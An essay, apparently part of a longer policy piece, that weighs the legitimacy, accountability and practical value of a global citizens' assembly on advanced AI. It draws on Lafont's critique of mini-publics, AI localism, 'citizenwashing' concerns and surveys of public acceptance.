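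Lafont doesn't think that consent solves the problem. People who freely authorised a dictator, and could withdraw their permission later, would still not be governing themselves in the meantime. An assembly that was right more often than the public wouldn't solve it either, because a correct decision may still conflict with a person's own aims. She doesn't object when people who know little about a subject follow a party or organisation whose values they share, since they have some reason to expect it to choose as they would.

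Supporters of mini-publics present them as both a mirror of the public and a filter that removes ignorance and prejudice. An earlier essay, *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017), argues that neither quality can justify the other. If the aim is better decisions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a random group always did better than experts, or than a jury chosen to exclude anyone with a bias. If the aim is to mirror the public, the filter is a problem, because members who have changed their minds no longer think as the public does. The food and climate assembly's 29-point shift on forests and animal farming is an example of this filtering, and the larger such a shift is, the less the vote reflects current public opinion.

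Lafont argues, in an abstract quoted in *Lafont: Democracy without shortcuts* (2020), that a mini-public is a superfluous shortcut if its recommendations have to win over the wider public before they take effect. But if they go straight into a decision without public debate, she argues, they are illegitimate.

"Superfluous" seems too strong, as Lafont's own later examples suggest. She accepts that social movements could use a mini-public's findings to contest a policy, that voters could use them to understand a referendum, and that people need trustworthy sources of information on new or uncertain questions. A newspaper can similarly improve public debate without any power to decide. Advanced AI raises new and uncertain questions, so this help would be useful there.

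The Brazilian woman's charge of illegitimacy is much harder to answer if the assembly has binding power. The usual reply is that she already has to live with choices made by executives in San Francisco whom she didn't elect either. This is true, and it makes an advisory assembly look like an improvement, but it doesn't show that she should obey another group she didn't choose.

Organisers could make deference better informed by grouping the published votes according to what members said, before the final lottery, about whether to allow advanced AI. The Brazilian woman might learn that, of the 20 members who first said "never", 15 later supported the inspectorate. If she also says "never", she has some reason to think she would have come to support it too. The organisers should merge any group with fewer than ten members, so that nobody can work out how a particular person voted.

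### No voters, no parties and no world public

Voters can dismiss a minister who makes a terrible decision about AI, but nobody can dismiss an assembly member, who will have gone home before the consequences appear. An assembly that wrote limits for the whole world would also lack the checks that apply to juries, with which supporters often compare assemblies. Jurors go home too, but an elected parliament can change the laws they apply, and a higher court can correct their mistakes.

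Publishing the votes, reasons and dissents makes members answerable in a weaker sense, and a reunion after six months lets critics question them. That is probably enough for an advisory body. A body that could order OpenAI or a Chinese developer to stop would need a proper appeals process and some way to remove members who took bribes.

Within a country, public debate can also make up for some of an assembly's weaknesses. Irish voters heard months of argument about abortion before they voted on the assembly's proposal. The world has no election, governing party or television news in common, so a global recommendation could go from a hundred members to a few officials without wider debate. The practical answer is to hold the debate separately in many countries. If parliamentary committees in Brazil, India and Germany each held a hearing on the same recommendation, they would not create a global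 public, but opponents who answer to voters would challenge the text.

Political scientists who study parties and movements raise the related objection that democracy depends on lasting groups whose members share interests, quarrel with other groups and compromise because they will meet again. Members of an assembly that dissolves after eight weeks lack that reason to compromise. Their evidence includes the American debate over a formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families. It took about ten years, and not everybody was happy, but most of those involved could accept the result.

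Organisers should not expect too much of an assembly that nobody supports after it ends. If an AI developer ignores the recommendations, former members can't strike, sue or organise a boycott very effectively, but a trade union or patients' association can. Organisers should therefore introduce members to such groups before the final vote and ask the groups afterwards which recommendations they will campaign for.

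Lasting groups leave out some people whom a lottery can reach, though. A farmer who has never used a chatbot doesn't belong to an association for people in that position, and people who might lose their jobs in five years haven't formed a union yet. The rules for advanced AI may also have to be settled in less than ten years.

### The case for local bodies

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, object that a global assembly has no public authority "with teeth" to report to, so it is likely to produce a set of broad principles. They cite the one-sentence points of the 2021 declaration and find it hard to name a concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for participants.

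They would rather share the money among local and regional bodies, an approach they call AI localism. They see four advantages. Local people know how a system works in their own hospitals and schools, and they can watch decisions being made, which builds trust. Repeated contact can also earn a system a "social licence", meaning the community's informal consent to its use. Finally, a local citizens' assembly can give its recommendations to an institution with the power to carry them out. GovLab, the research centre Verhulst co-founded, keeps a database of local AI governance with 153 examples.

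This argument is convincing for many uses of AI. A university can decide whether students may write essays with a chatbot, and Snohomish County can decide whether its staff must disclose AI-written emails, without consulting people in other countries. The 22 calls of the 2026 assembly are more specific than the 2021 declaration, which weakens the complaint about vague texts but not the complaint about missing institutions.

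Localism helps much less with the proposed question. Snohomish County can refuse to buy a system but can't stop a company from training one, and its residents would share the danger if that company lost control of it. Only a few national governments and companies can set the pace of development. An assembly in California or Beijing would be closer to those decisions, but it would leave out nearly everyone else they affect.

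Verhulst and Chwalisz want several levels of governance, including the global one, to work together. Global and local assemblies compete mainly for funds. The $3 million for a global assembly would pay for six local ones at $500,000 each. If no state or developer had agreed to reply by April 2027, six local assemblies with real recipients for their recommendations would be a better use of the money.

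### Providing cover

A powerful organisation can gain from an assembly without changing anything. Petit and Oleart's work on "citizenwashing" concerns EU policy, but an organisation could gain much more from an assembly on superintelligence. Suppose members vote 82 to 11, as in the earlier example, to let inspectors stop the training of more capable systems. The developer could admit some inspectors and announce that humanity had given it permission to build superintelligence, even though some of the 82 might have preferred never to build it and voted for inspectors as their second choice.

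To prevent this, members should also vote on whether anyone should build such systems at all. The response agreement could require signatories who quote a result to give the vote count and link to the minority report. Former members should be able to publish a correction within a few days if someone misrepresents them. A determined press office could still misrepresent them, but journalists would have the correction to check against.

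Lafont describes a subtler kind of cover. Suppose a proposal would have won 65% in a referendum, but voters with no opinion follow a mini-public's advice and raise the result to 80%. Opponents would face what looked like overwhelming public support, though some of it was only trust in the mini-public. The same could happen with governments. If 30 small states endorsed an assembly's text because it came from an assembly, campaigners should not count them as 30 independent judgements on AI.

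Members may sometimes be right to refuse to continue. If a developer announced midway through the assembly that it would train the disputed system whatever the members decided, they could vote to suspend their work and publish the reason. This would probably embarrass the developer more than another recommendation would.

### When people accept a verdict

A government has more reason to take an assembly seriously if that government's citizens would. Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien of how non-participants view a citizens' assembly. Respondents were significantly more likely to accept the outcome if they saw the members as people like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for how much each respondent liked the outcome.

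Respondents wanted members who were "like me" in not being politicians, but they also wanted enough members who resembled them on the trait that mattered most to the question. They thought it important to include people from the opposing camp too. Both findings support the proposed target for attitudes to AI. Someone who wants no limits on developers is more likely to accept a verdict if members with that view took part, and may also want campaigners for a ban to be there.

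The survey can't show that people accept an assembly because its members resemble them, since people who already like an assembly may be quicker to see its members as similar. Lafont adds that the researchers don't say in which respects members had to be similar, and that public approval can't settle whether it is right to defer to an assembly. That is fair, but an assembly that nobody accepted would have no authority in practice, even if it were legitimate in theory.

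In a survey of 15 European countries, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that support for citizens' assemblies was strongest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political abilities and a dislike of elites. An experiment within the survey showed that support also rose when respondents learned that other citizens shared their opinions. This suggests that some people support assemblies because they expect to agree with the result, but an assembly has authority only if people who disagree with the result accept it too.

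All of this concerns assemblies within a country, where respondents share a government with the members. Polls on world institutions give a rough idea of what people think of global assemblies. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli (2024) surveyed people in 17 countries and found widespread majority support for a world government, provided it was democratic and dealt only with global problems. The main exception was the United States. But a world government is a far bigger step than an advisory assembly, and people who support either in principle might still reject decisions they dislike.

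Before they recruit anyone, organisers could test whether a global citizens' assembly's recommendation would carry more weight than an expert panel's. They could ask 2,000 people in each of several countries whether inspectors should be able to stop the training of AI systems. They would then tell half of those who say no that a global citizens' assembly had recommended it, and the other half that a panel of experts had. Both halves would be asked whether their government should go along with the recommendation. The survey should say that the assembly is imaginary. If 800 people in a country were opposed, a gap of more than about seven percentage points between the halves would be good evidence that one source carried more weight. If the assembly carried more weight in America and Europe but not in India, the organisers would have most work to do in India.

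### Consent in Washington, Beijing and the companies

The American and Chinese governments have different reasons to be wary. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to exercise centralised control over AI. A year later, according to Landemore and Tang, fear of losing to China was still the main argument of American officials and developers against binding rules. American officials could see even an advisory assembly as a first step towards international control.

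China has been much friendlier to international institutions for AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and Beijing has long wanted the UN to play a central part. But it sees this as cooperation between governments that respect one another's sovereignty. A foreign group that recruits Chinese citizens by lottery and invites them to criticise policy would not fit that model. The assembly could therefore face objections from Washington to its global scope and from Beijing to its independence.

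Any binding limit would have to come from the US and Chinese governments. In mid-September 2026, their presidents were planning to meet about two weeks later (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). An agreement between them could slow the AI race more than any assembly could. An assembly could still give negotiators a proposal that neither side had written, which each might find easier to accept than one from the other.

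The companies' statements have gone further than either government's. Amodei's September statement mentioned both global coordination and "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits, and OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits of their own. But the companies still set the terms when they invite evaluators inside or agree on limits with competitors. A better test of their intentions would be whether they sign a promise to answer an assembly without yet knowing what it will recommend.

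António Guterres, who has insisted that AI must always remain under human control, is stepping down as UN secretary-general after ten years. His successor takes office in January 2027, three months before an assembly would have to open. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) describes this as a critical moment for global AI governance. The new secretary-general could commit in writing to receive the assembly's results and publish a reply, without waiting for Washington, Beijing or any developer to agree. The commitment would create no power over any of them, but it would give the assembly's members one recipient they could hold to a deadline.
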